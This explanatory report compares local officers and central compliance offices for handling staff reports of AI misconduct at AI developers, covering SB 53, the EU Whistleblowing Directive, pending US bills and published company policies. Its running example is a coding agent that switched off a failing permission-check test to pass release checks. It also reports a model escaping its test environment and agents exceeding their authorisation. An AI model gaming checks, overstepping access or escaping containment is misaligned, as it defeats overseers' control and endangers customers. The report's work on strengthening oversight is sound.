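# Local officers for handling staff reports of AI misconduct inside AI companies

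## What local officers do, what they hear about, and what the law requires

A local officer is an employee with a defined role in handling colleagues' concerns within one team, site or business unit. Some local officers only explain which reporting channels exist. Others advise colleagues in confidence, pass concerns on, or investigate them. A central office, usually the compliance department, coordinates the officers and keeps a restricted register of all the company's cases. Several fields outside AI have such networks. Hospitals in England have Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who hear staff concerns about patient care and working conditions, and Australian research institutions have officers for suspected breaches of research integrity. No AI developer has published a description of a complete network of this kind, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on raising safety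 concerns.

### Three kinds of concern

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is reading the change history of an internal coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent had instructions to get a new release through its automated checks. One of them tested whether the release asks permission before it touches live customer systems, and when that test kept failing, the agent switched it off. The engineer tells the team lead. A week later, the lead sends the launch review a summary in which every check has passed, without mentioning the disabled test.

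The agent's action was model misbehaviour, meaning that an AI system acted against its instructions, its safeguards or its developer's intentions. Nobody has been accused of anything yet, so the work is more like incident response than a disciplinary inquiry. Someone has to save the logs before they are routinely deleted, cut back the agent's permissions, and find out whether it has done the same thing elsewhere. Real cases can be far more serious than a disabled test. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists more everyday forms: agents that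 take on tasks or open data beyond their authorisation, and agents that pursue a goal by a strategy their developers did not program and cannot easily follow.

The team lead's summary may be staff misconduct, which is a person breaking the law or company rules in building, testing or using AI. That depends on what the launch rules required the lead to disclose and what the lead knew when writing it. The lead may have carelessly copied a row of green ticks from a dashboard, or may have edited the summary to hide a gap. To find out which, an investigator from outside the team has to read messages, interview people and hear the lead's account before making any finding, because the lead could lose their job as a result.

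The lead might also reply that the test had given false alarms for months and has no bearing on this release. If company rules leave that judgement to the lead, the engineer and the lead have a safety disagreement, meaning a dispute over whether a decision about AI risk is right, in which nobody need have broken a rule. It needs a technically competent reviewer who did not make the decision and can get it reopened, because interviews and message logs will not settle it. The engineer also needs an answer with reasons. Debevoise advises companies that staff may have valid concerns but not see competing priorities, and suggests explaining to them the costs and risks of the alternatives. This advice is useful once a company has examined the technical question, but a company that offers the explanation earlier is just politely closing the report without checking it.

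If an internal channel accepts only reports of broken rules and excludes disagreements, a company can reduce the number of concerns it has to hear by writing fewer safety rules. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) raised a similar objection to a draft California policy report that seemed to limit whistleblower protection to dangers that also "violate company policies". In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they argued that such a limit would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies, since each new policy would create new grounds for protected complaints.

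One concern can involve all of this, as the engineer's does, and filing it under a single category leaves part of it unaddressed. If the person who receives it files it as a software fault, somebody restores the test and closes the ticket, but the false summary stays in the launch record. If it goes only to a disciplinary investigator, the agent may keep running with the same permissions for weeks during the interviews.

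### Why a company might put officers inside teams

The most obvious reason for having local officers is that they know the technical context. The engineer's account makes sense only to someone who knows what the disabled test was for, how much freedom the agent normally has and what a launch summary ought to contain. A compliance generalist can learn this, but slowly, and may ask the team lead for help. Debevoise recommends that investigators of AI complaints have AI expertise or access to consultants who do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts it as an advantage of California's law that employees can take concerns to colleagues responsible for safety incidents, because those colleagues are well placed to assess the risk. Both sources support the need for expertise near the point of reporting, but neither discusses officers placed in teams, and a central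 office could also supply that expertise by hiring engineers.

Trust is harder to generalize about because it depends on the people involved. An engineer who is not yet sure that anything is wrong may find it easier to talk to a familiar colleague than to fill in a form for a department in another building. A worry like this is only a concern until the company formally records it. It then becomes a report, and the company's duties to respond begin. A local officer can talk through concerns that would never have reached a hotline.

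Local officers may therefore give early warning of problems, which matters because a disabled test is easy to restore before launch but may be hard to restore afterwards. They might also notice that several colleagues have separately mentioned the same agent, but the central office can connect cases from different teams only if local officers pass on enough information.

The same closeness is also the main worry about local officers. An officer on the engineer's team may report to the lead, owe the lead a performance review, have a bonus that depends on the launch, or simply be the lead's friend. In a group of eight people, even a discreet question about one disabled test can reveal who raised the concern. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, tells them in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to ask how independent the reporting function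 is from management and legal staff, and whether they trust the people who will evaluate the concern. Staff may trust a local officer who isn't independent. A central team may not be independent either. AIWI found it unclear how independent OpenAI's central compliance team is of the company's legal, personnel and executive interests.

### California's SB 53

We found no law that requires an AI developer to run a network of local officers. The laws in force require a working channel for reports but let the company decide who staffs it.

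The most specific of them is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, including the internal channel. In late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That count is almost a year old, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run above the threshold.

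At these companies, the Act's special protections apply to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody yet knows exactly which employees this includes, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI points out that one kind of critical safety incident is harm from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a broad reading would cover everyone in information security, while a narrow one would cover only part of the safety team. Contractors fall outside the definition, even though developers often rely on them for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluations. A company can avoid the question of who is covered by opening its reporting channel to everyone, and AIWI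 reads OpenAI's policy as opening it to all employees.

Section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can disclose information anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. Those rules require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

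The company must give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on the status of the investigation and the company's response. In practice this rules out a one-way suggestion box, because the company must be able to reply to people who report anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. "Officers" here means corporate officers, the company's senior executives, not local officers. If a disclosure alleges wrongdoing by one of these executives or directors, the Act does not require the company to share the disclosure or its response with that person.

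The exception takes the accused executive off the distribution list, but it does not specify who should run the case instead, and it leaves the executive's close colleagues on the list. It would not apply in the engineer's case, because a team lead is normally neither a corporate officer nor a director. Nothing else in the section keeps a report away from the manager it concerns, so a company that wants that safeguard has to write it into its own procedure.

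Section 1107.1(a) also affects how much authority a local officer should have. It bars retaliation against covered employees for raising concerns, but only protects disclosures to certain recipients. Outside the company, these are the state Attorney General and federal authorities. Inside it, they are a person with authority over the employee and another covered employee with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue". A local officer with safety duties and formal power to look into safety concerns probably fits that last description, but one who can only listen and hand out leaflets may not. A careful company would tell staff which of its officers count as recipients under the Act, or give all of them enough authority to count.

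The threshold for danger is high. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human directs falls outside the definition, whatever its scale.

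The agent's conduct is what first caused alarm, but it is probably harder to bring under the Act than the lead's omission, because one disabled test rarely amounts to a risk of 50 deaths. If the company's published framework promises that launch reviews will include all safety test results, the omission may breach that framework. For a large developer, such a breach violates state law, and any employee, covered or not, can report a violation with protection under California's older whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. If the lead and the engineer merely disagree about whether the test matters, the engineer has no protected disclosure to make unless the possible harm reaches the catastrophic threshold.

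A local officer could also cause the company to miss SB 53's reporting deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An officer who hears about such deception and spends three weeks considering it in confidence may let the 15-day deadline pass. Officers therefore need to be able to recognise these incidents, and their promise of confidentiality needs an exception for them.

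### The EU Whistleblowing Directive

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, adopted in 2019, applies to ordinary employers as well as AI developers. Each member state must turn it into national law, so details vary by country. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) covers people who learn of a breach through their work in a company or a public body. These include employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, according to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu. A red-team contractor, whom SB 53 does not cover, can therefore use the Directive's protections in Europe.

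Article 8 of the Directive requires private companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel. Those with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Under Article 9, the company must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. SB 53 sets no deadline for acknowledgement but requires monthly updates. A developer subject to both laws can use one procedure that meets the stricter terms of each, acknowledging the report within seven days, updating the reporter every month, and explaining its actions or plans within three months of the acknowledgement.

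Corporate groups have disputed what Article 8 requires of their subsidiaries. Many wanted a single channel at the parent company, where a specialist team could handle all reports. In June 2021 the European Commission took the view that each legal entity with 250 or more workers needs its own channel, because the Directive allows only smaller entities to share. A group channel could exist alongside the local ones, as an option for the reporter. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 instead lets one company in a group run the channel for the others as an outside provider, while each subsidiary remains responsible for stopping any breach.

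The Commission argues that staff should be able to find someone competent within their own company. The groups answer that a central team has more experience, is further removed from local managers and can spot the same problem in two countries. Much the same disagreement arises over local officers, one level further down. But even the Commission's strict reading applies only at the level of the legal entity, so a subsidiary with 300 workers can satisfy it with one impartial person who works nowhere near the engineer's team.

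Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act and the protection of the people who make them, under Article 87 of the Act (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported the Commission's clarification that legal protection against retaliation would not automatically extend to reports about the Act before that date. Protection may still depend on the country, since artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might be late in putting the change into effect.

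The Directive covers only breaches of law, so it excludes a safety disagreement that involves no breach, much as California's law excludes one below its catastrophic threshold. Staff who suspect a breach of the AI Act can report it outside the company first. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the largest models, has its own reporting tool. According to eucrim, the office must confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines do not bind employers, but dissatisfied staff can compare their company's own channel with them.

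### Pending federal bills in the United States

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

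The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. It covers more than SB 53 because it protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues regard this standard as the bill's defining feature and note that federal law has used it for government employees for decades. Such a law could protect the engineer for reporting the agent itself, without first finding a broken rule, if the agent endangered customers in some concrete way. The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company.

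In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that work on the bill continued through November, when lawmakers were circulating chip-export provisions to add to it. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress sits in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced.

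Other proposals could weaken existing state law. The main one in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. In exchange, under Section 9(b), states could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risk. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

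Trahan has since changed course, releasing an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". Obernolte had not signed on to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote their roundup. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unreleased. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

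The original FRONTIER Act might have left SB 53's anonymous channel in place, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas that Section 9(b) names. But staff can use the channel to report violations of California's transparency rules, and they would have fewer violations to report if federal law displaced those rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately raises the same problem. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents, and would therefore undo most of the flagship laws in California, Illinois and New York. After public criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause that overrides state law.

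## Choosing between a central office and local officers

The law lets companies decide who staffs a reporting channel, so a company setting one up must first decide where to put those people. Arrangements differ in who receives a report, who assesses it, who investigates, who decides the outcome, and whom staff can bypass. OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have published enough to answer most of these questions about their own arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic run their channels centrally. IBM has people in its business units, but they mainly review projects.

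### OpenAI

Most reporting routes at OpenAI lead to the Compliance team. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lets staff who suspect misconduct go to their manager, Compliance, HR, the legal department or a security investigations team. They can also use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports orally or in writing and has run around the clock since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance manages the line, tracks each concern, brings in subject experts and tells the person who raised it the outcome as far as it can.

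OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns a credible allegation of a legal or policy violation to one of its investigation teams, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI does not define who that manager is. For the engineer who found the disabled test, it would probably be the team lead's own boss, who may also be responsible for getting the release out on time. Someone close to the project would then help decide the outcome, even though a central team had investigated.

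OpenAI handles AI safety concerns through a separate procedure, which it does not treat as a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If necessary, they escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's policy doesn't provide for local officers, but managers do part of the same work. OpenAI expects them to listen, take concerns seriously and "promptly escalate issues" through the reporting channels. The policy sets no deadline for this, and a manager who decides that a remark over lunch wasn't a concern may not pass it on. The engineer told the team lead, as the policy encourages, but this made the lead responsible for escalating a problem that the lead's own summary left out.

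In OpenAI's view, ordinary research, product and launch discussions are often the best place for safety concerns, because resolving such concerns "can be a high context endeavor". The same reasoning supports having local officers. But the people with the most context in those discussions are often the ones whose decisions are in question. A trained local officer from a neighbouring team would know most of what the team's lead knows and have less to lose from a delayed launch.

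Staff can easily bypass their manager by starting with HR, Legal or Security, but they may find Compliance harder to avoid. For AI safety concerns, the only additional channels in the policy are Compliance and the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. An anonymous report to the Integrity Line therefore still reaches Compliance, but without the reporter's name. Staff may also go to outside authorities at any time without telling the company.

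In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that staff could also report to a board member or board committee (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). OpenAI's January 2026 policy doesn't include the board in its examples of where to take a misconduct concern, so an employee who had read only the policy might not know about this option.

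Some of OpenAI's arrangements are already local. Staff at some international sites can go to a grievance committee, and staff in India can take a sexual harassment complaint to an Internal Committee, which conducts the inquiry under Indian law. In the EU, anyone who reports a concern can ask to meet Compliance in person. The arrangements for contract workers are weaker. OpenAI asks them to take misconduct concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. It relies on that employer to pass on what is relevant, so what the central team learns about misconduct among contractors depends on the employer's judgement.

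### Anthropic

Anthropic has published a reporting policy only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that other misconduct was covered by policies Anthropic had not published. At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to work out whether the disabled test was related to the framework. If it was an ordinary product check, the concern would belong in a channel that outsiders cannot examine.

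In the version that Anthropic published in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for putting the framework into practice. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president. Staff could report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, a compliance software company.

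This arrangement sent reports to a technical expert senior enough to act quickly, but it also created a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. An employee who believed that Anthropic had released a model in breach of the policy might therefore have had to report the decision to the person who approved it, who could then have closed the case by interpreting the policy differently.

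Anthropic gave its staff a revised reporting policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added an Integrity and Compliance team and a choice of senior recipients, and let staff ask informally about a possible breach. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version, though it has since updated the Responsible Scaling Policy itself several times, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

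Version 3.4 also promises staff a choice of who receives their reports. Besides the Responsible Scaling Officer, the recipients must include at least one executive who does not report to that officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is better than having a single recipient, although the executive may still be a close colleague of the officer who wants the same model released.

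Anthropic promises a board recipient for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer, but not for reports about other executives. That may explain why the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for reports about senior executives. OpenAI and Google received full marks on that item.

Anthropic also promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to investigate reports promptly, but the policy does not name an investigator. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether substantiated or not, and must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Directors can therefore ask why a case is taking so long or why the company dismissed it, but they depend on management's account of the case.

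Several recipients also make it easier to miss a pattern. If one employee tells the Responsible Scaling Officer about a model's odd behaviour and another tells a different executive, neither recipient may realise there are two reports. Someone has to keep a shared case register, and a compliance team is the obvious choice.

### IBM

According to IBM's own descriptions of its AI ethics governance, each of its business units has "focal points", employees who are the first contact for questions about the ethics of a technology. For example, a team planning a tool to rank job applicants would take the plan to its focal point, who would assess the risk, help the team reduce it, and refer the plan to IBM's AI Ethics Board if the case was difficult.

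IBM's board is a central body with members from different parts of the company. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees its work. IBM also has a network of volunteers who promote responsible AI among their colleagues. A volunteer may hear about a problem early, because people talk to enthusiasts, but the board decides whether a project goes ahead.

Focal points mainly review projects, and skill at that work, such as spotting a biased ranking tool, does not prepare someone to handle complaints about colleagues. A team that brings a project for review wants approval and has a reason to explain what it is doing, so the discussion can be open. The worst result is usually a changed or cancelled plan. When someone complains about a colleague, the person complaining may want to stay unnamed, the person accused has a right to answer, and someone may lose their job.

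Approving projects can also conflict with handling complaints. Suppose a focal point had approved the permissions of the engineer's coding agent. If the engineer then reported the disabled test to the same focal point, that person would be assessing a failure of their own earlier advice. An AI developer could copy IBM's idea of naming a person in each unit, but it should keep approving projects separate from handling complaints, or at least have someone else handle complaints about projects the focal point approved.

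IBM's descriptions are its own account of how the structure should work, so they are poor evidence of how often focal points stop a project or how often teams avoid them.

The table below compares the three arrangements. The Anthropic column combines the revised reporting policy with version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Staff misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly AI projects and their risks |
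| Who receives the matter? | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior recipient | The business unit's focal point |
| Who assesses it? | Compliance, with subject experts for safety concerns | Not named in the Responsible Scaling Policy | The focal point, then the AI Ethics Board for difficult cases |
| Who investigates? | One of several central teams for misconduct; no formal investigation of safety concerns | Not named in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Focal points and the board review the project, not a person's conduct |
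| Who decides? | The "appropriate manager", after discussion with the investigator; safety decisions stay with their owners unless Compliance escalates them | Not named in the Responsible Scaling Policy; the board receives updates | The focal point for simpler cases, the board for difficult ones |
| Who can be bypassed? | The manager; also Compliance, at first, in misconduct cases | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear |

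### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The Future of Life Institute credited only two of the nine AI companies in its 2026 index, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and xAI had none, and Meta's policy was available only to the people it covered.

Google's public Code of Conduct lists where staff can take concerns, but the detailed policies are internal. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google said that its board or audit committee, its compliance or legal department, and HR shared responsibility for whistleblowing. It also reported having AI experts within the whistleblowing function. OpenAI reported only that its whistleblowing function could consult the company's AI experts, with safeguards to protect case details.

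Google has since repeated the general assurance without publishing details. In autumn 2026, some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from ever criticising the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google responded that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders "through dedicated internal channels". An employee deciding whether to use those channels would want to know which leaders receive the concern and what happens if it is about one of them.

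Meta was developing a procedure for AI risks when it answered the 2026 survey. The procedure would let employees report breaches of the company's safety framework, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, anonymously if they wished. According to the Future of Life Institute, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people could act on a serious warning, but the Chief AI Officer is also likely to be responsible for the work that many reports criticise, and the published outline includes no way to report without going through that officer.

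xAI's arrangement is harder to assess because the fullest account is a set of survey answers from 2025. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its compliance or legal department oversaw whistleblowing, and that staff could report to the legal department, HR or a public authority. The only category of concern it selected was violations of laws and regulations. On those answers, the engineer could report the agent through this channel only if someone had probably broken the law.

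According to the index, Microsoft publishes annual whistleblowing statistics. Such figures help outsiders see whether staff use a reporting channel, but they do not replace a policy that explains who handles the reports.

None of these companies told the Institute that it had officers inside teams. This is weak evidence that they have none, because the questionnaire did not ask about such officers directly. Their answers do suggest that legal, compliance and HR departments usually handle this work, and that a developer adding local officers would probably add them to an existing central office.

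### A central office alone

The simplest design is one team that receives, assesses and investigates every report. It can apply the same standard to every case, keep a single register, and notice when several teams complain about the same agent. Its staff do not work alongside the people they investigate or share their launch deadlines.

Central investigators also get more practice. If 2% of employees raised a serious concern each year, a company of 5,000 would have a hundred cases a year, enough to keep several investigators busy. A local officer responsible for fifty colleagues would get about one case a year, too few to gain much experience of running interviews. The 2% rate is only an illustration, but the difference in experience would remain at any plausible rate.

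However, the central team may be too far away to hear about problems early or understand them quickly. It can understand them faster by hiring AI experts, as Google reports doing, or borrowing them from elsewhere in the company. Borrowing costs less, but only five people may understand an unusual system, and several of them may have built it. Neither approach helps the team hear about problems early, because an expert in the compliance department cannot assess a concern that an engineer never sends there.

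A central office that is separate from the team may also not be independent of senior management. The Future of Life Institute scored companies out of ten on having a demonstrably independent person or department to receive reports. Google got 8, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 each. The scores are based on documents and survey answers, not on how the companies handled real cases, but they still give reason to doubt that sending a report to headquarters ensures impartial handling. If senior managers want a launch as badly as the team lead does, staff at a company with only a central office have no other internal route.

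### Local officers alone

In the opposite design, each team or site has its own officer, who handles a case from start to finish. The officer understands the work, can speak to the engineer the same afternoon, and does not need to explain secret research to anyone outside the group. This may be enough for a small technical problem. The officer asks someone to restore the test, checks that it was done, and tells the engineer.

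The design fails when the case involves someone important to the officer. An officer who reports to the team lead cannot credibly investigate the lead's summary, and nobody else can take over. Officers also come to apply different standards. One may treat a disabled test as a serious breach while another treats it as normal engineering. If the same agent had disabled tests in both teams, neither officer would find out.

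SB 53 also makes it harder for the largest developers to rely on local officers alone, because someone has to collect disclosures from across the company for the quarterly report to directors and ensure that the staff who made them get monthly updates. Appointing a person to do this is the start of a central office.

Purely local handling makes most sense where the units are almost separate companies, such as subsidiaries with their own management and legal duties. Even then, a subsidiary needs someone outside it to receive complaints about its leadership. The European Commission's view that large subsidiaries need their own channels supports local access, but it does not rule out informing the parent company.

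### Local officers under a central office

A company can also split the work. Local officers hear concerns, explain the options and pass reports on, while the central office keeps the register, assigns investigators and follows up. Staff who do not trust their local officer can go directly to the central office.

This arrangement would suit the engineer well. An officer from a neighbouring team would recognise at once why a missing permission check matters, and could have the agent's logs saved that day. The central office could then search its register for other reports about the agent and choose an investigator with no connection to the launch, so that the colleague the engineer trusts would not also have to investigate the lead impartially.

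An additional layer also gives reports another place to get stuck. The officer may wait for more evidence before telling the central office about a case. Details can change in the retelling. Managers may stop passing on concerns because they assume this is now the officer's job. If OpenAI appointed local officers, it would therefore need to keep its duty on managers and give each officer a deadline for passing on reports.

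A network of local officers also cannot fix a central office that lacks independence. If thirty officers send their reports to a compliance team that answers to the executive pushing for the launch, the network extends that executive's influence to all thirty officers' conversations with staff. Officers need a way to reach the board or a board committee when the central office is part of the problem. Without one, the company would do better to spend its money on making the central office independent before it recruits anyone else.

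Secrecy between teams makes the combined design more useful but harder to run. AI developers restrict who can see their most sensitive research. In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans that included multiple clearance levels and separate compartments for sensitive information. Under its current Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. A compliance generalist may therefore be unable to read the evidence in a case or even learn the project's name.

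An officer who already works inside the restricted group can understand the concern without a new clearance. But if no one else who handles reports is cleared, the company relies entirely on local handling where outside scrutiny is most difficult. At least one central investigator needs clearance for each restricted project before a case arises, so that the project's managers cannot delay the clearance. The register can hold a project code, the type of concern and the date, which is enough to connect related reports without describing the research.

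Anonymity will be weak in such a small group under either design, and an officer should tell the engineer this at the start. Reporting to someone outside the group keeps the conversation private, but the details of the report can still reveal who made it.

### Which design suits which company

No published work compares these designs inside AI companies, so choosing among them is a matter of judgement. Headcount is a reasonable starting point. In a start-up of sixty people, everyone knows everyone, so six local officers would have very little independence and would add a lot of meetings. One trained person and a recipient outside management, such as a board member or an external service, would be more useful. In a company of several thousand, staff may not know anyone in Compliance, so appointing nearby officers becomes worthwhile.

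The number of sites can matter more than headcount. A company with 400 staff in one building can manage with a central team that people see regularly. If the same 400 are split between San Francisco, London and Bangalore, a headquarters team will be off duty for part of the other offices' working day and unfamiliar with some of the local law. One officer at each site would then help, even if no site is large.

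A company should appoint its first local officers where staff are most likely to raise technically difficult concerns. A central team can deal with most concerns about expenses or harassment, but concerns about an agent's behaviour or a safety test usually require knowledge of machine learning. A medium-sized developer could place its first officers with the teams that train models, run agents with broad permissions or carry out safety evaluations, and leave the rest of the company to the central office.

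For most large AI developers, local officers under a central office look like the best choice, because these companies tend to have difficult technical work, restricted projects and several sites. The case is weaker for a company that cannot give the officers time for the work, or will not let them go to someone above the central office.

| Circumstances | Design to start with | What it needs in order to work |
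|---|---|---|
| Small company, one site, little secrecy between teams | Central office alone, perhaps one trained person | A recipient outside management |
| Medium-sized company, one site, a few highly technical teams | Central office, with local officers only in the high-risk teams | AI expertise that does not come from the team under investigation |
| Several sites or countries, even with modest headcount | One local officer per site under a central office | Direct access to the central office and knowledge of local law |
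| Large company with many technical teams | Local officers under a central office | A shared register and a fixed time for passing on reports |
| Restricted projects that few staff may know about | Local officers inside the restricted groups, under a central office | A central investigator cleared before any case arises |
| Subsidiaries that run almost as separate companies | A local channel in each, with limited central coordination | An outside recipient for complaints about the subsidiary's leaders |
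| Central office closely tied to the executives who approve launches | No new local officers yet | A route to the board and a more independent central office |

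## Dividing the roles, from information point to investigator

A company that splits the work between local officers and a central office has to decide what each person may do with a concern. Australian universities and research institutes, which follow the Australian Code for the Responsible Conduct of Research, have detailed rules for this. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a government body that funds medical research, publishes guides to the code with two partner organisations. The main one, the *Guide to Managing and Investigating Potential Breaches of the Australian Code* (2018), assigns advising, assessing, investigating and deciding to separate roles. The guide is still in use, and the Australian Research Council, in its *ARC Research Integrity and Other Misconduct Policy* (2026), which took effect in September, asks institutions to confirm that they handled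 each complaint under the guide or an equivalent process.

### Six roles in Australian research

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a senior colleague invented some of the data in a paper. The student can first talk to a Research Integrity Advisor, an experienced researcher the university has appointed to give advice. The advisor explains the student's options, which are to drop the worry if it clearly falls outside the code, to use another procedure, such as the one for bullying, or to make a written complaint.

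The adviser may not assess or investigate the complaint, or contact the colleague. Adelaide University's *Investigating and Managing Research Conduct Procedure*, in force since December 2025, also bars advisers from assessing a complaint's merit. An adviser can therefore tell the student that inventing data breaches the code, but not that this colleague probably invented data.

If the student complains, the complaint goes to a Designated Officer, a senior manager or academic who oversees the case from then on. This officer checks that the complaint concerns a possible breach of the code and gives it to an Assessment Officer, who collects and secures the relevant records and may ask the colleague to clarify facts. The assessment considers only whether the complaint, if true, would amount to a breach. After the Assessment Officer reports back, the Designated Officer dismisses the complaint,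 has it resolved locally, refers it to another procedure or sends it for investigation.

A Panel of one or more people investigates. The Designated Officer writes the allegations and chooses the Panel's members, who may come from outside the university. The officer also gives the colleague a chance to object to the members. The Panel examines the evidence, hears the colleague's response and decides whether it is more likely than not that a breach occurred. It can recommend action but cannot impose it. The colleague can comment on a draft or summary of the report before the Panel finishes.

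The Designated Officer then sends the final report, with recommendations, to the Responsible Executive Officer, typically the vice-chancellor or a deputy, who decides whether a breach occurred, how serious it was and what the university will do. Any discipline follows separate employment rules. If the colleague thinks the process was unfair, a Review Officer who has held none of the other roles can review the procedure but does not rehear the case.

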